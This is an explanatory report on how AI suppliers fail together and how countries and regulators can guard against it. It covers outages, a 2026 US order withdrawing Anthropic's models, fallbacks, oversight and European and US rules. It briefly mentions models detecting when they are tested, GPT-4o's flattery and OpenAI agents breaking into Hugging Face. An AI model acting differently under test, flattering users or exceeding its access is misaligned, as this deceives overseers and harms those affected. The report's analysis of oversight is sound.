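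Better evidence would come from the order and pattern of the failures. If two services share a data centre that loses power, both should start to fail at nearly the same moment, and requests sent to other data centres should still work. In a cascade, traffic to the second service should rise sharply just before that service fails. If the causes are separate, neither pattern should appear, and each company's engineers should find a fault that would have stopped their service regardless of the other outage.

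Chance is a better explanation than it may seem, depending on how often each service fails. Suppose three services each have a noticeable failure on the same fraction of days, independently of one another:

| Each service fails on | All three fail on the same day |
|---|---|
| One day in 20 | Once in 22 years |
| One day in 10 | Once in 2.7 years |
| One day in 5 | About three times a year |

The rates are invented, but they illustrate how much the frequency of triple failures depends on what counts as a failure. If each service fails four times as often, all three fail together 64 times as often. Counting every slow hour as a failure will therefore produce many coincidences, while counting only complete worldwide outages will produce almost none. Failures within a few hours of each other are also rarer than failures on the same day.

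People would have been just as surprised if a different combination of services had failed together, which makes a coincidence more likely. If six well-known services each fail independently on one day in ten, at least three of them will fail together on about one day in 63, or almost six times a year. The timing of the September failures is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that they were not a coincidence, though the calculation doesn't show that they were.

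### What an outage costs

A second AI service is a much less effective backup if some outages stop both services. Suppose two services are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If they fail independently, both will be down together for only about 13 minutes a year. But if 10% of each service's downtime has a cause that stops both, they will be down together for about four and a half hours a year, roughly 20 times as long. A buyer who compares the two suppliers' uptime would not see this difference, because each supplier's uptime is the same in both cases.

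Short outages can hurt some users more than others even if the total downtime is the same. The Portuguese hospital can lose its summaries for an hour on Sunday afternoon without much trouble. If it loses them in the hour before the morning round, and each of 30 patients' charts takes four more minutes to read, its staff immediately have two extra hours of reading to do. A tax office in Kenya can usually catch up the next day. The Chilean bank has to decide within seconds whether to let a payment through, so it needs a rule for when the model gives no answer. It can block payments and anger customers, or let them through and accept more fraud.

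A short outage may do less harm than a faulty update that nobody notices, provided that staff can still work without the model. Hospital staff, for example, would know that the model's summaries were missing. An outage becomes dangerous when software treats the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well, for example if a monitoring tool stops checking a power network but still shows normal operation.

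### Which fallback would have worked

The June order left customers without Fable 5 for nearly 19 days, whereas the large cloud outages of 2025 and 2026 ended within about a day. Engineers repairing an outage usually want service restored as much as their customers do. Anthropic could have turned its models back on within hours, but it first had to satisfy officials who had not published their requirements.

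Anthropic got 90 minutes' notice of the order, and its customers got almost none. Customers could reasonably have expected more warning of an order than of a technical fault, because governments usually announce trade restrictions in advance. A fallback that took a week to arrange would have been too slow for the night of 12 June, but it would still have covered most of the 19 days.

The order removed two models and left the rest of Anthropic's service running, so customers could switch to its older models. That fallback can fail in a technical outage, which can stop everything a supplier hosts.

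| Fallback | June order | September failures |
|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same supplier | Worked for ordinary tasks, since Opus 4.8 stayed on | Would fail if the supplier's whole service was down |
| Another American supplier | Worked, but the same government could restrict it too | Claude, Grok and ChatGPT were unreliable substitutes for one another |
| Open-weight model on the customer's own machines | Would keep running, with weaker results on the hardest tasks | Would keep running |
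| Manual procedure | Would work where staff still had the time and skill | Would work where staff still had the time and skill |

An open-weight model looks best in this comparison only because both cases involved losing access. It would need its own chips, staff and security updates, and a hospital that had never used it might discover in an emergency that the model couldn't read its records. It also could not have fully replaced Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. The alternatives for that work were weaker models or human experts, who are scarce.

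The usual advice is to build software that can switch between models. Mary Mesaglio, an analyst at the business consultancy Gartner, told Computer Weekly that organisations should design for this where possible. Switching can be as simple as changing the model name in a settings file, but instructions written for one model may work badly with another. The Chilean bank would have to test in advance how many genuine payments the second model blocks and how much fraud it misses. It would also have to repeat the test whenever either supplier changed its model. Otherwise, the fallback might answer every request but make the wrong decisions.

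## The argument that a few suppliers are easier to oversee

A country with several suppliers can switch when one fails, but inspectors then have more companies to watch. Some people therefore think a few closely watched suppliers, or even just one, would be safer than many.

### The case for a few suppliers

Skilled inspectors are scarce. Suppose they have 6,000 hours a year in total, and a serious flaw takes 1,000 hours of testing to find on average. With three suppliers, each gets 2,000 hours, and the chance of finding such a flaw in a given model is about 86% (1 − e⁻²). With thirty suppliers, each gets 200 hours and the chance drops to 18%. This advantage disappears if all the models have the same flaw and the inspectors share their findings, because any of the 6,000 hours could then reveal it. Having fewer suppliers therefore helps inspectors most with flaws that only one supplier's model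 has.

Repairs are also simpler with only a few suppliers. Anthropic's new filter covered every Fable 5 customer at once, and the June order showed that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn worldwide in an evening. If there were thirty suppliers, each would have to make the repair separately, and the slowest might take months.

Fewer rivals may also mean less pressure to cut safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known version of this argument, a mathematical model in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI is safe. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins.

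If the leading team's ability exceeds the next team's by Δ (delta) and both choose the same level of care, s, the second team could win by cutting its care by slightly more than Δ. Its AI would then be safe with a probability of about s − Δ. If it doesn't cut its care, the leader's AI is safe with probability s, but the second team values that outcome at only 1 − e, where e is how much it minds losing. The second team therefore maintains its care only if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ. This means s can be no more than Δ/e, so the size of the leader's lead limits how much care it can take.

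If each team's ability is a random number between 0 and 1, the leader is ahead by 1/3 on average with two teams and by 1/6 with five. When teams think losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the average chance of a safe result is 33% with two teams and 17% with five. A team with no rivals takes every precaution. The chances are this low because the model assumes one winner takes everything, whereas real suppliers share a market. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. Inspectors who published comparisons of unreleased models might therefore make a race more dangerous.

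### One project or several

Some people would go further and have a single project build the most advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would end up running such a project. He thought it could protect the weights from theft and stay far enough ahead of China to leave time for safety work. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposed an international version, in which one institution would develop the most advanced AI and everyone else would have to stop.

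Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the national version in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and leaned against it. Merging Western companies' AGI projects into one would end the race between them, but it might speed up the race with China. The single project might have better security, but it would be a more tempting target for spies. They worried most about concentrated power, because whoever controlled the project would have no Western rival to hold them back.

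A national project has another drawback for countries that buy AI. A government that runs the only supplier would both sell the AI and inspect it, so foreign customers would have to trust its account of its own mistakes.

### The weakest link

If one dangerous release anywhere can harm everyone, each extra supplier adds to the risk. But the number of suppliers may matter less than how careless the worst one is. Suppose three careful suppliers each have a 0.1% chance per year of releasing a model that causes a worldwide disaster, and a careless fourth has a 2% chance. The chance of at least one disaster in a given year is 2.3%. Merging the three careful suppliers into one would lower it only to 2.1%, while stopping the careless one would lower it to 0.3%.

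Even well-meaning suppliers can add to the risk. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained that when several people can each take a step that affects everyone, whether it happens depends on the most optimistic of them. If ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release, and they judge independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will get it wrong. If they all make the same mistakes, the chance is 10%. Correlated errors make a dangerous release less likely here, for the same reason that a shared supplier lowers the chance of at least one failure.

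The argument applies most clearly to open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, July 2026), which sets out the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. Users can remove most safeguards fairly easily after release. The hardest to remove is careful filtering of the training data, which developers must do before training the model.

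Close oversight of a few hosted suppliers may therefore provide only 3 to 12 months of protection against a dangerous ability, unless it also covers the developers of open-weight models. A power company could still use that time to repair the flaws that the hosted model has found before criminals can download a model that finds them too. But a rule that limited the number of American suppliers would not prevent the release of an open-weight model in China.

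### How good oversight would have to be

The earlier break-even calculation gives a rough target for oversight. If harm grows with the square of the number of countries hit, a supplier shared by twenty countries has to be about 14 times as reliable as separate ones, so oversight would have to prevent about 93% of its serious failures. If only 10% of failures have a common cause, the supplier has to be 2.2 times as reliable, so preventing 55% is enough.

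To prevent a failure, inspectors must have access to the relevant information, spot the flaw and get the supplier to fix it. If each step succeeds 90% of the time when the previous ones have, oversight prevents 73% of failures. That is enough when a tenth of failures have a common cause, but not when all of them do, in which case each step would have to succeed almost 98% of the time. The requirement is higher still if inspectors could also prevent some failures at separate suppliers. If they could prevent a third of the failures there, they would have to prevent about 96% of failures at the shared supplier.

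The calculation also assumes that the inspectors care equally about failures in all twenty countries. An American inspector might never look for a fault that appears only in Portuguese medical notes.

### What inspectors can see

A supplier can find patterns in its records that no customer could spot. When Claude models misbehaved on unrelated websites, only Anthropic could tell that the cases had a common cause. An inspector with access to those records could have made the same connection, and such inspections would be much easier at three companies than at thirty.

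But an inspector can't learn everything from a supplier's records. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that knowledge is scattered along the supply chain. The developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how customers use it. The firm that adapts the model often has less technical skill, and the final user knows the task but may never hear about the weaknesses. Some risks appear only when the parts are combined. An inspector at the supplier in our example could learn that the model sometimes drops details from long documents, but not that nurses in Portugal have stopped checking its summaries. Microsoft funded the research, and spreading responsibility along the chain could suit a company that sells AI, but it is hard to dispute that nobody sees the whole chain.

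The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI could also fill part of this gap. However, *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) reports that EU negotiators agreed in May to delay the main rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Inspectors may also find it hard to follow what happens inside the supplier. According to Casper and Mindermann, developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, so even their own staff may struggle to understand and verify the checks. Business AM's *Europese Commissie vraagt Anthropic en OpenAI om uitleg over veiligheidsproblemen* (2026) reported in November that EU officials worry the newest models are getting harder to monitor.

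### Whether inspectors find the flaws

Outside testers have a good record with jailbreaks. AISI found a limited one for Fable 5 within hours. But jailbreaks are relatively easy to look for, because the tester knows in advance what counts as success. An allergy missing from one summary in a thousand is much harder to find, as is a fault that nobody thought to test for, such as GPT-4o's flattery. Casper and Mindermann add that models that can detect when they are being tested have become a major practical problem for safety testing.

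Testing before release also misses any changes the supplier later makes to the system prompt, the filters or the serving software. Most of the bad updates described earlier were changes of this kind. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the service continuously, which is another reason to want few suppliers.

Casper and Mindermann also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, suppliers' failure to use those methods is a bigger problem than inspectors' lack of skill, and it matters a great deal whether anyone can make suppliers use them.

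### What European law requires

The AI Act places special duties on suppliers of the most capable models. A model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its supplier has to test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the main risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

The European Commission first used its powers to enforce them a year later. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some leading developers how they guard their models, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen did not name the companies. A company that ignores repeated requests risks a fine. The Commission can also test models itself, order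 specific measures and, as a last resort, fine a company up to 3% of its yearly revenue.

After several incidents, including one in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They complain that the most demanding duties rest on what suppliers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those claims, such as test results or the amount of computing power used. So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions, and suppliers can't report flaws they have missed.

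The Act also doesn't cover everything that matters for correlated failure. Shelby distinguishes rules about whether an AI system is trustworthy from rules about whether a service keeps running when something breaks. The AI Act is the first kind. A bank can use an accurate, fair and well-documented model and still have no backup if the supplier withdraws it.

### Suppliers that are critical to finance

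Financial regulators have the second kind of rule. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate technology companies as critical. They consider how many important services depend on a company and whether its customers could replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* also lists IBM, Bloomberg, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services.

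OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that AI developers would probably qualify in future but gave no date, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. The companies may expect supervision to be useful, or they may want to tell banks that regulators already watch them.

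Britain has a similar scheme. According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Treasury decides which companies are critical, usually on the regulators' advice. In July 2026 the Treasury chose the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is mainly an AI developer. Google makes leading AI models, but the Treasury designated it for its cloud business, and the British oversight covers only specific services that the financial system relies on.

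Regulators in both places can therefore ask whether the cloud that runs a bank's model would survive a power cut. They have less power over the company that trained the model. Even with the cloud companies, the EU's lead overseer can inspect and demand information but afterwards issues only recommendations, with penalties only in some circumstances. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators will have over American cloud companies, even though the list includes some of those companies' EU subsidiaries.

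Adding OpenAI and Anthropic would still help, because no single bank can tell how many others depend on the same model. But the rules would also need to change, because they focus on how long a service may be interrupted, which doesn't cover a model that stays available but gives wrong answers. Shelby proposes that banks also set a limit on how inaccurate a model may become, and regularly test the model on questions whose answers they know. He adds that a documented fallback doesn't count as a control unless it has the resources it needs to work.

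These rules protect banks and the people who use them. The Portuguese hospital's contract with its AI supplier is outside both schemes.

### Early testing in the United States

The American government has the easiest access to the leading suppliers, but its formal process for reviewing their models is voluntary. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

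Ten days later, the government used export controls to block Fable 5 anyway. Bove reports that when it lifted them, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release and to assign its own research teams to the work. The company has an obvious reason to keep this promise, since officials have shown that they can take its best product off the market. The testing is called voluntary, but it is now backed by the threat of another block, and the government has published no rule for when it would impose one.

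Outsiders can't judge how good the tests are either. CBS News reported that the administration finished its testing framework in August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but had still not published it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) also found that many details were confidential. Some secrecy makes sense, because a public list of tests would help suppliers train their models to pass them. But a hospital abroad can't tell whether the testers looked for anything besides help with cyberattacks and weapons. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can verify.

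A second executive order and an accord with the industry followed on 29 September. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Some members of Congress want the government to have stronger powers over AI suppliers. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended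 actions, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would do more than anything now in force to make suppliers act on what inspectors find.

### Whom the inspectors work for

All three bills would give the power to block models to the department that sent the June letter. That department answers to American politicians, while much of the harm from a bad model could fall on people who can't vote for them. A supplier's home government has powers that its foreign customers do not:

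| What a government wants to do | United States | European Union | A country that only buys access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine a model | Tests before release, by voluntary agreement | Can demand information and run its own tests | Can test the public service, or ask the supplier for more |
| Make the supplier fix it | Export controls and federal contracts | Can order measures and impose fines | Can negotiate, or stop buying |
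| Withdraw it everywhere | Did so in June 2026 | Can act only within its own market | Cannot |

Kenya could pass its own AI law, but a supplier that disliked it could leave the country and lose very little revenue. Suppliers are more likely to comply with EU law because the EU's market is large, and they may then make the same change for everyone because one version is cheaper to maintain. A Chilean bank would then benefit from European inspections without paying for them.

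The interests of the home government and foreign customers often coincide. A filter that stops criminals from using Fable 5 protects a Portuguese hospital as well as an American one. But these interests can also conflict. Bove quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying the government had spent the two weeks of the shutdown making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Many foreign customers would probably have welcomed that refusal. American intelligence agencies might also want a flaw in foreign systems to stay unfixed, which would give their inspectors a reason not to disclose it.

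International oversight could reduce this problem, but it hardly exists yet. EU and British regulators signed an agreement in January 2026 to cooperate on critical suppliers to the financial sector. The open letter to EU leaders supports Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that includes incident disclosure and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Chile is not a member of the G20, and Portugal and Kenya take part only through the European Union and the African Union.

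If a compact let member countries share test results, those without testers of their own would gain most. Such a compact would be easier to arrange with three suppliers than with thirty. The United States would still have to agree, because the most important companies are under its jurisdiction.

### Too important to punish

A regulator's threats work only if it would carry them out. If it bans one of ten equally large suppliers, each of the others must take on 11% more customers. With three suppliers, the remaining two must each take on 50% more, and with two, the other must double in size immediately. If the ban would leave hospitals without their AI tools, the regulator may decide that leaving a faulty model in use is the lesser evil, and a supplier that knows this has less reason to obey.

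Banks that were too big to fail created the same difficulty in 2008. The usual reply is that regulators have options short of a ban. They can order a new filter, make the supplier restore an older version or impose a fine, none of which cuts off customers completely. The June order, for instance, left Anthropic's older models running. But a government would find it much harder to withdraw a model that hospitals had used for two years than one that was three days old.

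### Regulators who need the companies' help

Inspecting an advanced model takes computing power and expertise, and the suppliers have most of both. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes researchers' argument that the EU's approach increasingly gives large technology companies a shared role in managing the rules they are supposed to follow. The companies could then shape those rules to suit themselves. A supplier can also propose the tests, provide the computers to run them, and later hire the people who did the testing.

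Having more suppliers could help, because an inspector in a dispute with one can ask another whether a demand is reasonable. But thirty small suppliers would not necessarily provide better experts than three large ones, and they would stretch a small agency further. A more direct remedy is for governments to pay for their own testers and machines, as Britain does with AISI. That cost is easier to justify when the testers have only a few companies to cover.

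### Fewer comparisons

Some flaws are noticeable only when there is a better model to compare against. FAR.AI's comparison, for example, included two models that withstood its attacks. Without them, the suppliers of the other two could have said that nobody could make a jailbreak cost more than $300. Similarly, a doctor who has used only one model may assume that all models drop details, and so not complain.

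Two or three suppliers provide most of this benefit, so the objection applies mainly to relying on a single project. Inspectors can also compare a model with its own earlier versions, with open-weight models or with people. These comparisons are less useful once a model is much better than all of them, because no one can say how good it should have been.

### AI that checks AI

People can't read everything a widely used model writes, so inspectors will need AI to help them check it, as suppliers already do. But models from different suppliers share many mistakes. Suppose a model makes an error in 2% of summaries, and a second model checks them all. If the checker misses 10% of the errors, 0.2% of summaries are still wrong afterwards, but if it tends to make the same mistakes and misses 60%, 1.2% are still wrong. An inspector who assumed the two models were independent would not notice the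 difference, because the remaining errors are the ones neither model detects.

But the checker can be a simple program instead of a similar model, so that it doesn't share the model's blind spots. For example, a program can compare the allergies in a patient's record with those in the summary and report any that are missing. Nurses can also check a random sample by hand, which shows how many errors the automatic checks miss. Simple programs work best for faults that somebody can define in advance. There may be no way to write one for a doubtful diagnosis or a forecast of war, and an inspector would then have to rely on human experts, who are slow, or on another model that may be wrong in the same way.

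## Whether more suppliers would make failures independent

Long before AI, engineers hoped that separately built systems would fail independently. In N-version programming, a method from the 1970s, several people each write a program for the same task, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If each program fails independently on one input in 1,000, a given pair will fail together on one in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs do fail independently.

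### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

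Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would lead to about 126 such cases. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

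The most likely explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. For example, the programs had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the second possibility. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times, and the first failed on all 37 of those tests. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Using students from two universities didn't prevent shared faults either, since all the ones Knight and Leveson examined involved programs from both. Testing may also remove one-off slips more easily than shared misunderstandings, leaving a higher proportion of shared faults.

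A second program was still very useful. The average program failed on about 700 of the million tests, and the average pair failed together on about 13, so adding a second program cut failures by a factor of about 54. If programs had failed independently, the factor would have been about 1,900.

These were short programs, written mostly by people with little work experience, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other software. Some supporters of N-version programming also attacked the study, which led to *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But the problem is not limited to students' programs, because AI models from different suppliers also make the same mistakes more often than they would if their failures were independent.

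The main obstacle to N-version programming used to be the cost of writing the same program several times. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), AI has made programs so cheap that people are experimenting with many versions again. But if one model writes all the versions, they may have much more in common than versions written by 27 students.

### Three countries and three suppliers

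Adding suppliers can raise or lower the chance of joint failure, depending on how countries use them. Suppose Portugal, Kenya and Chile can choose among three suppliers, and each supplier independently has a 2% chance of failing in a given year.

| Arrangement | A given country fails | All three countries fail together |
|---|---|---|
| All use the same supplier | 2% | 2% |
| Each uses a different supplier | 2% | 8 in a million |
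| Each needs all three suppliers | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Each can manage with any one supplier | 8 in a million | 8 in a million |

If three suppliers each have a 2% chance of failing, independently of one another, the chance that all three fail is 0.02³, or 8 in a million, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. A country can end up needing all three to work without anyone planning it. A hospital might use one supplier's model to transcribe doctors' dictation, another's to summarise the notes and a third's to check doses. That hospital is almost three times as likely to be disrupted by a supplier failure as a hospital with one supplier, even though its three contracts make it look diversified.

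A country that can manage with any one of its three suppliers is much safer, but only if somebody notices a failure and switches. That is easy in an outage. If a model gives wrong answers, the country needs two correct models to outvote it. The chance that at least two of the three fail in the same year is 0.12%, about 150 times the chance that all three do (8 in a million). The table also leaves out disasters that one careless supplier could cause for everybody, and adding suppliers makes those more likely.

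The benefit of adding suppliers shrinks quickly once some failures have a common cause. The next table shows the chance that a country loses every supplier it could use. It uses the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each supplier's failures hits all suppliers at once.

| β | One supplier | Two suppliers | Three suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0.04% | 0.0008% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
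| 10% | 2% | 0.23% | 0.20% |
| 50% | 2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

With β at 10%, using three suppliers instead of one cuts the risk by a factor of ten, compared with 2,500 if their failures were independent. The second supplier accounts for nearly all of that tenfold reduction. A country that already has two suppliers would do better to replace one with a less similar supplier than to add a third. Lowering β from 10% to 1% cuts the risk to 0.06%, while adding a third supplier only cuts it to 0.20%.

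Unreliable switching between suppliers adds about as much risk as a common cause of failure. If two suppliers fail independently but switching from one to the other fails one time in ten, the country's risk is 0.24%.

### When everyone diversifies in the same way

*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale et al., 2011) deals with a related problem among banks. Suppose there are three banks and three investments, and each investment has an independent 2% chance of becoming worthless. If each bank puts all its money into a different investment, each has a 2% chance of failing, and the chance that all three fail is 8 in a million. If instead each bank spreads its money evenly over all three investments, and can survive losing a third but not two thirds, each bank's chance of failing falls to 0.12%. But the banks now hold the same investments, so they always fail together,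 and the chance that all three fail is about 150 times higher. The paper suggests that regulators could encourage banks to diversify differently from one another.

Countries face the same problem if they all choose the same AI supplier and the same fallback. If their first choice fails, they all switch at once. If the extra load then brings down the other two suppliers, every country in effect needs all three to keep working, and the chance of losing all three rises from 8 in a million to 5.9%. Suppliers can prevent this by turning some customers away, but those customers then have no fallback.

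After the failures of 3 September, some people suspected that users leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. OpenAI blamed a routing error, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

Countries could reduce the danger by agreeing to use different fallbacks, but each has little reason to choose a different one on its own. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* points out that a bank ignores the risk it creates for other banks by becoming more like them. Managers also tend to copy their peers because they are unlikely to lose their jobs for doing badly when everyone else does. Similarly, a health minister will find it easier to explain a failure that hits every country's hospitals than one that hits only their own after they picked an unusual supplier.

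### What separate training can fix

Two models with different names can still have learned the same things. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, a paper from November, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask how independent a developer can make models that are trained on a single dataset. In their mathematical setting, a developer trains several models on one random sample of correctly labelled examples. Each model answers yes or no, for instance to a loan application, and is accurate overall. They study the chance that all the models are wrong about the same person.

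A model may misjudge a person because its training sample lacks the information needed to judge them correctly. It may also misjudge them when the sample is adequate, if the random choices made during training turn out badly.

Adding more models doesn't help if the data they are all trained on lacks the necessary information. Suppose a rare allergy occurs in one patient record in 10,000, and a developer trains on 10,000 random records. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the allergy, and then every model trained on them has the same blind spot, however many there are. With t times as many records, the chance falls to about e⁻ᵗ. Getting it below 1% takes about 4.6 times as many records, and getting it below 0.01% takes about 9.2 times as many. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any training method needs an amount of data that grows in proportion to log(1/γ) to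 reduce the chance of joint failure to γ (gamma).

If the errors come from random choices made during training, however, training again on the same data can help a great deal. The proof requires a stable method, meaning one that nearly always gives the same answer about a person when the training sample changes but the random choices stay the same. Let q be the chance that one model is wrong about this person, and ρ (rho) the chance that two samples lead to different answers under the same random choices. If q is below one half, then with a probability of at least 1 − √ρ, the sample is good enough that k models trained on it are all wrong with a probability of at most (2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

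For example, if q is 5% and ρ is 0.01%, three models trained on a good sample are all wrong at most 0.13% of the time, compared with 0.0125% for independent models. The sample also has up to a 1% chance of being bad, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing. Such stability takes an enormous amount of data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend dividing the data and training each model on a different part, unless the developer needs stability for some other reason.

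A shared base model is another source of joint failure. Suppose half of all possible base models lead to a 1% error rate on some group of patients and the other half to 19%, for an average of 10%. Three products with separately chosen base models would fail together 0.1% of the time, but three products on the same base model would fail together 0.34% of the time, because a bad base model affects all three.

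The result about missing information implies that sharing data prevents gaps in national models' knowledge better than keeping it separate, at least if one example is enough to learn from. If twenty countries each train a model on 10,000 records of their own, the chance that all twenty sets of records lack the allergy is about 2 in a billion. But each set has a 37% chance of lacking it, so on average about seven countries will have a model with that gap. If they pool their 200,000 records, the chance that the pool lacks the allergy is also 2 in a billion, and otherwise every model trained on the pool will have had an example of it. When the data contain planted or mistaken examples, however, sharing gives every country's model the same fault.

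These theorems are about simple classifiers and random samples, so a government can't use them to determine how independent two language models are. But they do rule out removing every shared mistake just by training enough models on the same data.

### Six remedies

Each of the usual remedies addresses some kinds of failure and leaves others alone.

| Remedy | Failures it helps with | Main cost | Weak point |
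|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | Outages, bad updates and orders that affect one company | Connecting and testing two models | Shared mistakes, clouds and governments |
| Open-weight fallback | Loss of a hosted service | Chips, staff and security work | Often less capable, and nobody can recall a flawed copy |
| National or joint model | Foreign orders and poor coverage of local needs | Training and running the model | May depend on foreign models, chips or data |
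| Chinese and American suppliers together | Orders from one of the two governments | Security checks and political pressure | A crisis between the two could affect both |
| Fixed versions and staggered updates | Bad updates | Slower repairs | Faults that nobody notices in time |
| Manual procedures | Nearly all AI failures | Staff time and practice | Too slow for some work, and skills fade |

A country can keep a second supplier in reserve or run it alongside the first. A reserve supplier is cheap but helps only when someone knows that the first has failed. Running both costs about twice as much but can reveal wrong answers. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that took the second approach. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its wing flaps and slats, and if they disagreed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish railways ran two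 signalling programs, and if their results differed, the signals turned red. Neither system had to identify which program was right, because each had a safe way to stop.

A hospital can do the same by having a nurse read the chart whenever two models' summaries disagree about allergies. Suppose each model leaves out an allergy in 2% of summaries, and 40% of those omissions are shared by both models. Both would then miss the same allergy for 0.8% of patients, and the nurse would get no warning. With 30 patients a day, the nurses would read about five extra charts a week, plus any false alarms.

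An open-weight fallback doesn't have to replace everything the hosted model did. A country could buy enough machines for its hospitals' most urgent work and postpone its tax letters. The fallback is less attractive if twenty countries choose the same open-weight model, because an attacker could study its weights for months, wait for the hosted service to fail, and then use one attack against all twenty.

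### National and joint models

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that several acting together could preserve a meaningful choice. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that such countries, which it calls bridge powers, develop advanced models jointly. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent bridge powers already have, because it includes people who grew up in Canada or France and now work for American companies. The proposal also acknowledges that keeping up with the leading models would probably take far more investment.

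Countries that build a joint model still share a supplier. If all twenty use only that model, they are protected from an order in Washington but not from a fault in the model itself. It would help more as a second model for countries that also use a commercial one. Pooling specialised data, as the blueprint suggests, may help more than pooling computers, because most of the data behind leading models is already public and common to all the suppliers. Hospital records from twenty countries could fill gaps in public web data, though privacy law would make them hard to combine.

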